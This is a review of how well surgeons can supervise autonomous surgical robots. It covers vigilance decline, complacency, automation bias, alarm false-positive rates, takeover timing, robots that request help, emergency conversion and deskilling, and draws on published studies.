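The surgeon now misses three times as many faults, mostly because their criterion has become stricter, meaning they are less willing to report a problem. Their sensitivity has fallen by only about an eighth. The stricter criterion alone would have reduced hits to about 76%, while the loss of sensitivity alone would have reduced them only to about 87%. False alarms help distinguish the two causes, because a loss of sensitivity tends to increase them and a stricter criterion reduces them.

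One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the targets are. They start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer as they discover the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. A surgeon may correctly learn that most odd movements of a robot are harmless. But the right criterion also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a needless pause usually does far less harm than an injured nerve.

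Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in detection during a watch occurs because observers become more cautious about reporting a signal, rather than less able to distinguish one. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell during the watch in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an artifact of how sensitivity is calculated. Participants in many of these experiments raise almost no false alarms. When they become more cautious, their hit rate falls but their false-alarm rate barely can, so their calculated sensitivity drops even if their ability to distinguish signals hasn't changed.

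To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals, and for one group mixed in words for animals without four legs. These near misses drew more false alarms. When the team analysed only the targets and near misses, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that the argument ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and think it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss for every kind of watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another 2025 review, adds that researchers still rely heavily on hit rates and reaction times, which cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a shift in criterion.

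People may also stop looking for a while. Someone whose mind has wandered reports neither real faults nor false ones, and the formulas can wrongly score this as a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than of lost sensitivity.

What a hospital should change depends on why the surgeon failed to act on a fault. A clearer display may help a surgeon who cannot see the fault, but does little for one who sees it and hesitates, or one who is looking elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, a hospital would need to record needless stops as well as missed faults.

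### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that a machine's consistency can make people worse at monitoring it. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the malfunctions the software missed.

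*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, each shown by a pointer drifting from the middle of its gauge. When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, with either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions caught in every block. For the others, it alternated between those two levels from block to block.

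People in the variable group caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed after the fourth block. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the constant group did significantly worse in every later one. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between good and poor software. Predictable software seems to have discouraged checking even when it missed nearly half the malfunctions. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. Detection in the constant group improved but still did not reach the level of the variable group.

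All the participants knew the software was imperfect and they had to supervise it. But the experimenters had also told them to focus on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect may have been a sensible response to instructions. A hospital gives a supervising surgeon a similar message if it expects the surgeon to dictate notes or answer calls while the robot cuts.

In the 1993 experiments, the difference between constant and variable automation appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. This is a good argument for giving the supervisor no unrelated duties, but it does not prove that undivided attention would work in surgery, because the malfunctions in these experiments were frequent. In the early version, participants had to catch two every ten minutes even with the better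 software, while a surgeon might supervise a good robot for months without seeing a serious fault.

Real automation can be far more reliable than the systems in these experiments. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

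### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can occur even in the few seconds a surgeon takes to approve a plan. Some of the clearest evidence of this bias comes from doctors reading images.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

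Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, who did best, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows how readily people can come to trust an AI after a short run of good advice. It can't be used to estimate how often radiologists err in practice, because the researchers invented the AI's suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. Users might soon stop trusting a system with that error rate.

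Doctors do not always defer in this way. The 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues relied on AI advice only a little, and more when it was correct. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot experiment with mostly nurses, contrasts that result with its own, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. A surgeon's stated doubts about a robot are therefore weak evidence that the surgeon will overrule it.

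According to the 2010 review, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has given no warning. Adding an alarm to a surgical robot can cause this error, because the surgeon may start waiting for the alarm instead of watching the cut.

### Why alarms are not enough

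An alarm could help with the vigilance decrement because its performance does not decline through boredom, but when serious faults are rare, most of its warnings may be false. Suppose software checks a robot's cutting 100,000 times, and one check in every 1,000 coincides with a real fault. If the alarm detects 95% of faults and sounds falsely on 1% of normal checks, it will sound correctly 95 times and falsely 999 times.

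Of 100,000 checks, 100 involve real faults, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 normal checks, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are true. A surgeon who assumes that every alarm is false will be right about ten times out of eleven.

If a robot becomes more reliable but its alarm stays the same, a smaller share of alarms will be true. If faults become ten times rarer, that share falls below 1%. The manufacturer could raise the alarm's threshold, but the alarm would then miss more faults, as a person does when applying a stricter criterion. With the same sensors, and under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a threshold high enough to make half the alarms true would raise the share of missed faults from 5% to about 21%. Only better sensors or software can reduce both false alarms and missed faults at once.

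The robot could pause automatically whenever the alarm sounded, so that safety would not depend on the surgeon believing it. In the original example, this would produce more than ten needless pauses for every justified one. That might be tolerable if a pause lasts two seconds and does no harm, but not if the team has to repeat the registration each time. An alarm that uses the robot's registration also cannot detect an error in it.

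### Attention in the operating room

Anaesthetists have long done work that resembles supervising a machine. Loeb's *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays* tested the attention of eight trainee anaesthetists during 60 real operations by making false abnormal values appear on the patient monitor. The trainees took 61 seconds on average to respond and missed 16% of the 439 values, even though each value stayed on the screen for five minutes.

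Those delays would be far too long if someone had to stop a drill. However, the trainees were not neglecting an emergency, because the number was false and appeared without the other signs of a deteriorating patient. A few trainees also cannot represent experienced anaesthetists. The experiment shows that a person who is in the room and responsible for the patient can monitor a screen for five minutes without noticing an abnormal value.

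Surgeons can miss things in the middle of their field of view. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) asked surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Some saw ordinary video, and others saw video with augmented-reality outlines of the anatomy. The researchers had placed two unexpected findings near the target, a critical complication and a loose screw. None of the 15 people with the outlines noticed the complication, compared with 7 of the 17 without them. Yet the outlines improved accuracy, reducing the typical distance from the target from 4.1 mm to 2.1 mm.

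Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It can happen to people who are neither bored nor idle, since the participants were busy with a task they did well. Similarly, a display that helps a surgeon check whether the robot is following its path could make the surgeon less likely to notice bleeding beside it. Most people using the ordinary video also missed the complication, so removing the outlines would not have made the participants reliable watchers.

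In teleoperated surgery, the surgeon's distance from the patient adds another difficulty. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, Gaba, Ash and colleagues (2025) asked 152 surgeons and trainees in 35 countries about situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Forty-nine respondents (32%) agreed that robotic surgery had harmed their situation awareness compared with conventional keyhole surgery. Of these, 39 blamed sitting at a console away from the team, 36 reduced visual perception and 27 poorer communication.

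Surgeons with more robotic experience were less likely to report the problem. They may have learned to compensate, or surgeons who disliked the console may have done fewer robotic operations. The survey recorded opinions and did not test what anyone noticed. But immersion in the console's three-dimensional view may also shut out distractions, as Wong and Crowe (2023) point out in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*.

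Wong and Crowe also describe how bedside staff can become disengaged during robotic surgery. A console surgeon can control several instruments and the camera, which leaves the assistant and scrub nurse with less to do. Their attention can drift, and they may start side conversations. When a robot performs a step by itself, the surgeon may end up in the same position, present and responsible but with little to do.

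A rare emergency can then catch the whole team unprepared. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* (Krog, Spanager and colleagues, 2025) analysed discussions among six teams that had just faced a simulated massive bleed. One assistant surgeon said that her team seldom dealt with bleeding and was "a little bit behind" in realising what was happening. Another described the surgeon at the console as "somewhat detached from what is happening in the room". Both anaesthesiologists distrusted the console surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, and one explained that blood could collect outside the camera's view. Their distrust was useful because it led someone with different information to check.

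These studies come from ordinary anaesthesia, image-guided surgery and teleoperation. No published experiment appears to measure how well surgeons detect faults while supervising an autonomous robot over many operations.

### Is surgery too interesting for laboratory findings to apply?

Surgeons can reasonably object that watching a dial for two hours is nothing like an operation, because they have years of training, the scene keeps changing and a patient's life may depend on what they notice. *"Vigilance" Discussed by ASA Panel*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), lists four conditions of the classic vigilance task. The watch is long and continuous, the signals are infrequent and irregular, they are easy to recognise, and the watcher's response cannot affect how often they occur.

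Supervising a knee robot meets these conditions only in part. The signals are infrequent and irregular, but cutting may last only minutes at a time, and a surgeon who stops the robot can prevent later faults. The signals may also be hard to recognise, a difference that does not help the surgeon. People have missed bad registrations even during short, attentive checks.

A busy operating room does not guarantee attention either. Loeb found that trainee anaesthetists detected abnormal values less well while putting patients to sleep and waking them up than during the quieter period between. They also looked at the monitor more briefly during the busy start of anaesthesia. Similarly, people in the complacency experiments neglected the automated gauges when they had other work but watched them well when they did not. An eventful operation may therefore prevent boredom but add other tasks that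 compete for attention.

The objection is strongest against borrowing numbers from the laboratory. Klein and Feltmate write that controlling an experiment can conflict with keeping it realistic, and that researchers have often altered tasks to produce enough false alarms for their calculations. Laboratory results therefore can't justify a claim that a surgeon will lose a fixed percentage of detections after 30 minutes. But autonomy removes much of what makes surgery absorbing, because the surgeon no longer performs the movement or feels the tissue respond. As robots take over longer steps, the surgeon's work will resemble the laboratory task more closely.

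### Keeping the watcher effective

Telling surgeons to concentrate is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest, since Mackworth's participants did no better when he urged them to be attentive. Giving surgeons something to do is more promising, but the choice of task matters. In a study of distractions among anaesthetists, Slagle (2018) cites evidence that extra tasks can relieve boredom and that a secondary verbal task improved lane keeping in a driving simulator. The study itself, conducted in operating rooms, did not measure whether the distractions affected performance. The complacency experiments show that extra work can be dangerous when it draws attention away from the automation.

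An active task should therefore require the surgeon to look at what the robot is doing. The surgeon could state the expected depth before each cut and confirm the actual depth from an independent measurement. Talking to the team may also help. People Gaba and colleagues interviewed said constant communication from the console kept bedside staff focused, although the study did not test this.

In two surgical-robot experiments, *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found that closer human involvement improved performance on complex tasks but made them take longer. For a simple horizontal incision, the robot worked best with minimal supervision. This supports asking for active work only at the difficult points of an operation.

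There is good laboratory evidence that breaks help people stay vigilant. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the fall in detection and the slowing of reactions. Five such breaks would add two and a half minutes to half an hour of milling. A bone-milling robot, unlike a patient's breathing, can often be stopped while its supervisor rests, so a break need not leave it running unwatched. Rotating supervisors would allow longer rests, but each replacement has to learn the state of the operation, and information can get lost at each change.

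Planted test events deal more directly with complacency. Loeb's experiments have already shown that researchers can insert false values into a monitor during real operations, so such tests could work outside airports and laboratories. A robot's display could occasionally show a simulated drift in the tool while the robot continued correctly or paused. The surgeon would have to report the drift and would immediately learn that it was a test. This would provide the feedback that reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. It would also make the robot's apparent reliability vary more without making the robot perform any worse.

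The tests should look like real faults. Loeb, in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies*, suggests that clinically relevant signals may measure vigilance better than meaningless ones. More frequent signals would probably also make surgeons more willing to report a problem. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. As the share of rows containing one rose from 2% to 36%, hits and false alarms both increased. A hospital that tests its surgeons often would therefore have to accept some needless stops.

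A surgeon might also dismiss a real fault as another test, so surgeons would have to stop first and find out afterwards whether the fault was real. A test might distract the surgeon at a dangerous moment, so the software should plant tests only when a pause is safe. Hospitals should be careful about grading individuals on the results, because a small number of tests gives an imprecise miss rate. If a surgeon misses 3 tests out of 20, the observed miss rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

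Attention tracking can show whether the surgeon is looking at all. Some cars already monitor their drivers and switch off assistance when they detect inattention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a 2024 driving study, notes that drivers can easily fool sensors that measure force on the steering wheel by placing objects on it to imitate a hand. An eye tracker is harder to fool, but it measures where the eyes point, not what the person has understood. Loeb's trainees usually looked at the monitor several times before detecting the abnormal value, and Dixon's participants missed a complication that was clearly in view.

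A tracker is therefore best suited to catching lapses in attention, such as when a surgeon turns to speak to a colleague. The robot could slow down or pause until the surgeon looks back, much as the experimental pedicle-screw robot stopped pushing when the user looked away. Resuming the same planned cut may take only a moment, but if the surgeon has to finish it by hand, takeover time matters too.

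## Handover: taking control back from the robot

Handover is the transfer of control from the robot to a human. Takeover time runs from the signal or event that calls for a human to the moment that person has effective control. Pressing a stop button may take a second, but someone then has to finish the operation, perhaps with different instruments and through a larger incision.

### How much time a takeover needs

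During a takeover, the surgeon has to detect the problem, understand it, reach the controls and act. If harm will follow after a time *T* unless someone prevents it, the takeover succeeds only when

*t*(detect) + *t*(understand) + *t*(reach) + *t*(act) ≤ *T*

Suppose a robot's cutting tool is moving at 2 mm per second towards a blood vessel 6 mm away. The time available, *T*, is the distance divided by the speed, or 3 seconds. The surgeon needs 1 second to notice that something is wrong, 1.5 seconds to realise that the tool has left its path, 0.7 seconds to reach the stop control and 0.5 seconds to halt the tool. The total is 3.7 seconds, so the tool cuts into the vessel. At half the speed, the surgeon would have 6 seconds and the tool would stop 2.3 mm short.

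Slower cutting makes the operation longer, although the robot could slow down only near critical structures. To do that, it needs an accurate map of where they are. If the registration is off by 2 mm, a vessel shown 6 mm away on the screen could be only 4 mm away, leaving the surgeon 2 seconds to take over.

A surgeon's average takeover time can be within the limit even when many individual takeovers are too slow. For example, if takeover times are normally distributed with an average of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of half a second, about one takeover in six will exceed a 3-second limit.

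The surgeon can save time by stopping the robot first and working out the fault afterwards. In the example, this cuts the urgent part of the takeover from 3.7 seconds to 2.2, which fits within the limit. Stopping first works only if the patient is safe while the robot stands still.

### When stopping the robot is not enough

A safe state is one that the robot can enter by itself and that does not make the patient worse while help comes. For a bone-milling robot, a pause with the tool withdrawn is usually a safe state, because the bone stays as it was and the surgeon can spend several minutes checking the registration.

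Stopping the robot does not stop bleeding from a vessel the tool has already cut. If the patient is losing 100 ml of blood a minute and the team needs five minutes to move the robot away and reach the vessel, the patient will lose another half a litre. The blood may also hide the vessel from the camera.

Freezing in place can also cause harm. A gripper holding a bleeding vessel shut should stay closed when the robot stops, but one pulling too hard on the bowel should let go. A manufacturer that programs one response for every fault will get one of these cases wrong. An instrument that stays fixed in space can tear an organ that moves with each breath. In partial nephrectomy, surgeons often clamp the artery to the kidney before they cut, and a long pause with the clamp in place would starve the kidney of blood.

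*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the carmakers' scale of autonomy, which includes the idea of a safe state. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe state in an emergency, and the driver can take over from there. The surgical scale takes its numbers from the carmakers' scale, but the version that Lee and colleagues used does not require a level 4 robot to be able to stop safely.

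A hospital therefore needs to know, for each step of an operation, what the robot does when it stops and how long the patient can tolerate the pause. That time becomes the new *T*, which might be an hour for a half-milled knee and a few minutes for a clamped kidney.

### Who should start the handover?

Either the surgeon or the robot can start a handover. A surgeon who has to decide when to step in must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next, as Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*. This is demanding, particularly since people detect fewer faults the longer they watch. If the robot requests help, the surgeon only has to respond to a signal. But the software can request help only for problems it detects, and it may not detect a bad registration.

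Expertise affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels, a non-surgical task. In each of four tunnels, everyone saw the same recording, in which the robot got stuck at a point the designers had chosen. Participants could intervene once, by marking a place on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers compared when people intervened with a reference point ten seconds after the robot got stuck.

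The 11 novices intervened earliest. The 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants waited until closer to the failure, and some explained that they were giving the robot time to recover. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see the effect of each intervention. The robot explored more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, although in one tunnel it did better without anyone's help. Novices' help made no significant difference overall, yet they were about as confident as the experienced group (7.0 against 6.8 out of 10, among the 19 people who gave ratings).

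Only five participants were experienced. The analysis also appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the differences are less certain than the paper's statistics indicate. Waiting delayed the tunnel robot only a little, whereas a surgeon who waited to see whether a cutting tool recovered could injure the patient. The experiment suggests that experience helps people judge when a robot will recover without help, but not that surgeons should intervene late.

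Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to signal when it needed help. More experienced participants were more willing to step in without being prompted. A surgical robot could allow both, since the surgeon could still press stop without waiting for a signal.

### A robot that requests help

Thompson and colleagues built a help signal for a research version of the da Vinci robot that moves soft tissue into a chosen shape. A depth camera records the tissue's shape, and a neural network compares it with the target shape and calculates the gripper's next movement. The team trained five copies of the network on the same 11,566 simulated examples, each from a different random starting point, and the robot follows the average of their outputs. If the five outputs disagree, the tissue is probably unlike anything in the training data.

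In 30 trials on chicken muscle, the amount of disagreement was much the same whether the robot went on to succeed or fail. The change in disagreement after the first movement was far more informative, because disagreement tended to fall further in the trials that succeeded. The team therefore programmed the robot to request a human whenever the drop was too small.

Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off between missed failures and needless requests. Thompson and colleagues express the quantity to minimise as

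*missed failures* + *P* × *needless requests*

where *P* is the probability that a needless request leads to a failure somewhere else, for example because it distracts the supervisor from another patient. If *P* is small, the robot should request help readily. If it is large, the robot should tolerate more doubt before it does.

The team then ran 40 new trials, half on chicken and half on beef. The robot would have failed in 21 of them without help. Disagreement about the gripper's position and disagreement about its rotation were separate signals, and the table shows how each performed.

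| Signal | Failures caught (of 21) | Needless requests (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 |
| Both together | 20 | 9 |

Whenever the robot requested help, a person took control of its arms from the console and finished the task. The robot would have succeeded alone in 19 of the 40 trials (47.5%). With the position signal, the robot and the person together succeeded in 38 (95%). Earlier research on robots that request help had mostly used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors, so testing real interventions on real tissue is an advance.

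However, the person did much of the work. With the position signal, the robot requested help in 23 of the 40 trials. It worked alone in the other 17 and succeeded in 15 of them. The paper reports that the signal allowed autonomous work in 78.9% of trials, but that percentage is based only on the 19 trials that the robot could have completed without help.

The robot failed so often because the tests included situations unlike its training, such as poor grasping points. On familiar tasks, it had succeeded in all 20 attempts. Failures should be rarer in routine use, so a larger share of requests would be needless. If the robot would fail at one task in 100, the same position signal would produce about 23 needless requests for every justified one.

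A threshold may also not suit a new task. When a person controlled one arm and the robot the other, the position signal triggered seven requests in ten trials, but only one of those requests was necessary. The rotation signal triggered one request, which was justified. Nobody could have known beforehand which signal would work for the new task.

The study shows that a robot can sometimes predict a failure early. It does not show how quickly a surgeon could respond, because the tissue was dead and the signal came after the first movement, which gave the person time to look at the scene before acting. Success meant reaching the target shape, whereas a real operation would also have to avoid damaging the tissue in the process.

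### Fifteen drivers at a surgical console

The closest experiment to a timed takeover at a surgical console studied driving. Levendovics and colleagues attached parts of a steering wheel to the hand controllers of a da Vinci console, fitted sensors to its pedals and connected it to a driving simulator. The console suited their purpose because users can see the display only with their head in the viewer, and a sensor detects when it is there.

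Fifteen licensed drivers aged 21 to 34 took part. In each of four runs, the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant kept their head out of the console and typed a text message on a phone. An alarm then sounded 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the participant had to look into the console, take the wheel and respond. In two runs, the pedestrian had stepped into the road from behind a vending machine. In the other two, the pedestrian was on the pavement and the alarm was false. Each version occurred once with oncoming traffic and once without. The researchers had warned participants of a penalty for braking unnecessarily.

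On average, participants first moved the controls 2.82 seconds after the alarm in runs that ended in a collision and 2.70 seconds after it in runs that did not. By then, at least nine-tenths of the available time had passed. These figures understate the takeover time, because a first movement of the wheel is not yet effective control. There were many collisions, mostly with the kerb.

After each run, participants answered questions to test their situation awareness, covering the cause of the emergency, the surroundings and details such as the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The average score was 3.87 in runs without a collision and 2.79 in runs with one, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.078). In the third and fourth runs, people with higher scores collided less often (correlations of −0.60 and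 −0.55). Takeover time was not clearly related to collisions. Awareness scores rose slightly over the four runs and collisions became less common in the last two, but takeover times did not shorten. Years of driving experience did not predict performance.

Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than reacting quickly. That is plausible, since someone who grabs the wheel without knowing about an oncoming car may steer into it, but the evidence is weak. Neither of the two correlations would pass the stricter test that statisticians usually apply when checking four runs separately. Participants answered the questions after the run, so a crash could have disturbed their memory of it. The questions also differed between runs, and every run took place at the same spot, so participants may have learned the location. The study had no comparison group of drivers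 who kept watching the road.

Levendovics and colleagues cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers to take over when nothing is urgent. These figures don't transfer directly to surgery because the drivers could take their time, and some were also busy with other tasks.

Surgeons and drivers also do different work when they take over. A driver sits in front of a wheel and pedals and does something familiar, while a surgeon may have to pick up a saw, change to keyhole instruments or move the robot out of the way. However, a milling robot can pause when it requests help, which a car in moving traffic often cannot do safely. A takeover time of 25.7 seconds would do no harm while the robot is paused, but 1.9 seconds could be far too long if a drill kept advancing towards a nerve. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure takeover times for each step of its own robot's operation, with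 surgeons who have been watching for a realistic length of time.

### Emergency conversion

Surgeons already practise one kind of takeover. When a teleoperated robot fails or a patient bleeds heavily, the team may have to convert to open surgery. They withdraw the instruments, detach the robot's arms from the ports in the patient's body (undocking), move the robot away and open the patient. This takes minutes and requires the whole team to work together.

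Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) produced the best-known count of how often robot faults interrupt operations. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, they used software to extract information from reports to the FDA's database of device problems, and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still treats their study as the most comprehensive source.

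Teams interrupted the operation in 1,104 of the reported events (10.4%). They restarted the system in 3.1% of all events, converted to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. Some teams did more than one of these. Reports describing a malfunction accounted for 305 of the restarts and 630 of the conversions.

Interruptions were much more common when the robot had stopped itself. The robots in these reports entered a safety state when they detected a fault they could not correct. If the state was recoverable, the team could restart the system and continue; otherwise, they had to stop using the robot. System errors led to a restart in 43% of the 536 reports that described them, and to a conversion in 62%. The controls a surgeon would use to take over can therefore be unavailable when they are needed. An autonomous robot whose backup plan is teleoperation through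 the same arms would also have this weakness.

One report shows how a protective stop can go wrong. An electronic component failed during a chest operation and put the robot into a non-recoverable state. The surgeon continued, operating the camera by hand, instead of converting to another surgical technique. The operation became very long, the gas that held the chest open for the instruments escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame poor training in handling technical faults.

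The FDA reports greatly understate how often this happens. Dividing the 630 conversions by the number of operations gives a rate of about 1 in 2,800. Alemzadeh and colleagues also collected published results from individual hospitals, where the average rate was 0.9%, or about 1 in 110. The two rates may not count exactly the same events, but a 25-fold difference suggests that many conversions are never reported to the FDA. Almost all the reports came from manufacturers and distributors. They concern teleoperated robots, so they cannot show how often an autonomous one would fail.

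Robots used in bone surgery also break down during operations. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) reports 546 events in the same FDA database for 2017 to 2021, of which 304 (56%) were hardware failures during surgery. When a hip robot fails, a surgeon who can still do the operation by hand can usually finish it without a larger incision, which makes the takeover easier than in abdominal surgery.

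Practice makes conversion faster. A review by Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues (2024), *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, describes an experiment by Zattoni and colleagues in which a team of experts simulated emergency conversion during robotic prostate removal. Over 20 simulations, conversion time fell by 55.2%. Slower conversions tended to contain more errors. Most came from doing tasks in the wrong order, but people also got in each other's way and contaminated sterile equipment.

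Rehearsal alone may not explain the improvement. After the first simulation, the team strengthened its leadership, defined everyone's role, improved its knowledge and rearranged the operating room. The experiment involved only seven people and had no comparison group. This uncertainty hardly matters to a hospital that can make all these changes at once, although it won't know which ones it could leave out.

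Mahendran and colleagues also describe an emergency undocking course by Melnyk and colleagues. Its 15 participants gained knowledge and confidence, made fewer mistakes in simulations and decided more quickly what to do. Neither programme measured results in real emergencies, which are too rare for a single hospital to study. All the studies in the review used da Vinci robots, which the surgeon operates up to the moment of failure. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot may first have to find out how far it had got in the operation, and drills for these robots would have to include that step.

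### Will supervisors keep the skill to take over?

A surgeon who lets the robot cut bone in every operation gets no practice at doing it. Robots are also most likely to hand over unusual cases, so the surgeon may have to do the hardest work with little recent practice.

The most widely discussed evidence on whether using AI erodes doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible polyps and used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

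Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

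The clinics changed during the study, and the doctors may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors might have inspected each bowel less thoroughly, but the study had no data on inspection times. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, advised caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

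The study's figures for colonoscopies with AI raise a further doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If it is real, either the software did not fully make up for the doctors' lost skill, or something else had reduced detection for everyone.

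Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. A hospital could treat this dependence differently from a loss of ability, since a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may recover much faster than one who no longer knows how.

A newer study found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

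| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The study is therefore reassuring, but it does not rule out a meaningful loss.

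The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian clinics removed the AI software before the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade once the AI is gone. A surgeon who takes over from a robot halfway through an operation is closer to the Polish doctors, because the robot is still part of the surgeon's everyday work.

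Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after it was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". But doctors also gain ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

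Colonoscopy also doesn't show the effect of losing manual practice, which may be the greater risk in surgery. The software only marked places on a screen, and the doctors still steered the camera and removed polyps by hand. A surgeon who supervises an autonomous robot loses practice with the hands as well as the eyes. A surgeon who replaces 100 knees a year and does five of them manually goes an average of more than ten weeks between manual operations. Nobody has shown how many manual operations would be enough to maintain the skill. Surgeons who train after such robots become common may never learn the manual operation well.

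### Relief between clinicians

Control also passes between people. Supervisors could relieve one another during an operation, though each change would risk losing information. Anaesthetists routinely hand over to each other, and researchers have studied the consequences in large numbers of patients.

Becker's ASC's *Anesthesia care handover during surgery linked to worse outcomes* summarises a 2018 observational study from Ontario of 313,066 adults who had major surgery. Within 30 days, 44% of patients whose anaesthetist had handed over completely to another had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers named poor communication as one reason.

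These are raw rates, and the two groups of patients probably differed from the start. A ten-hour operation is more likely than a three-hour one both to outlast an anaesthetist's shift and to lead to complications. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that hospitals record, but it is hard to adjust for the unexpected trouble that makes an operation run late. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* (2022) examined heart surgery in Ontario with the same kind of retrospective design, so it has the same problem.

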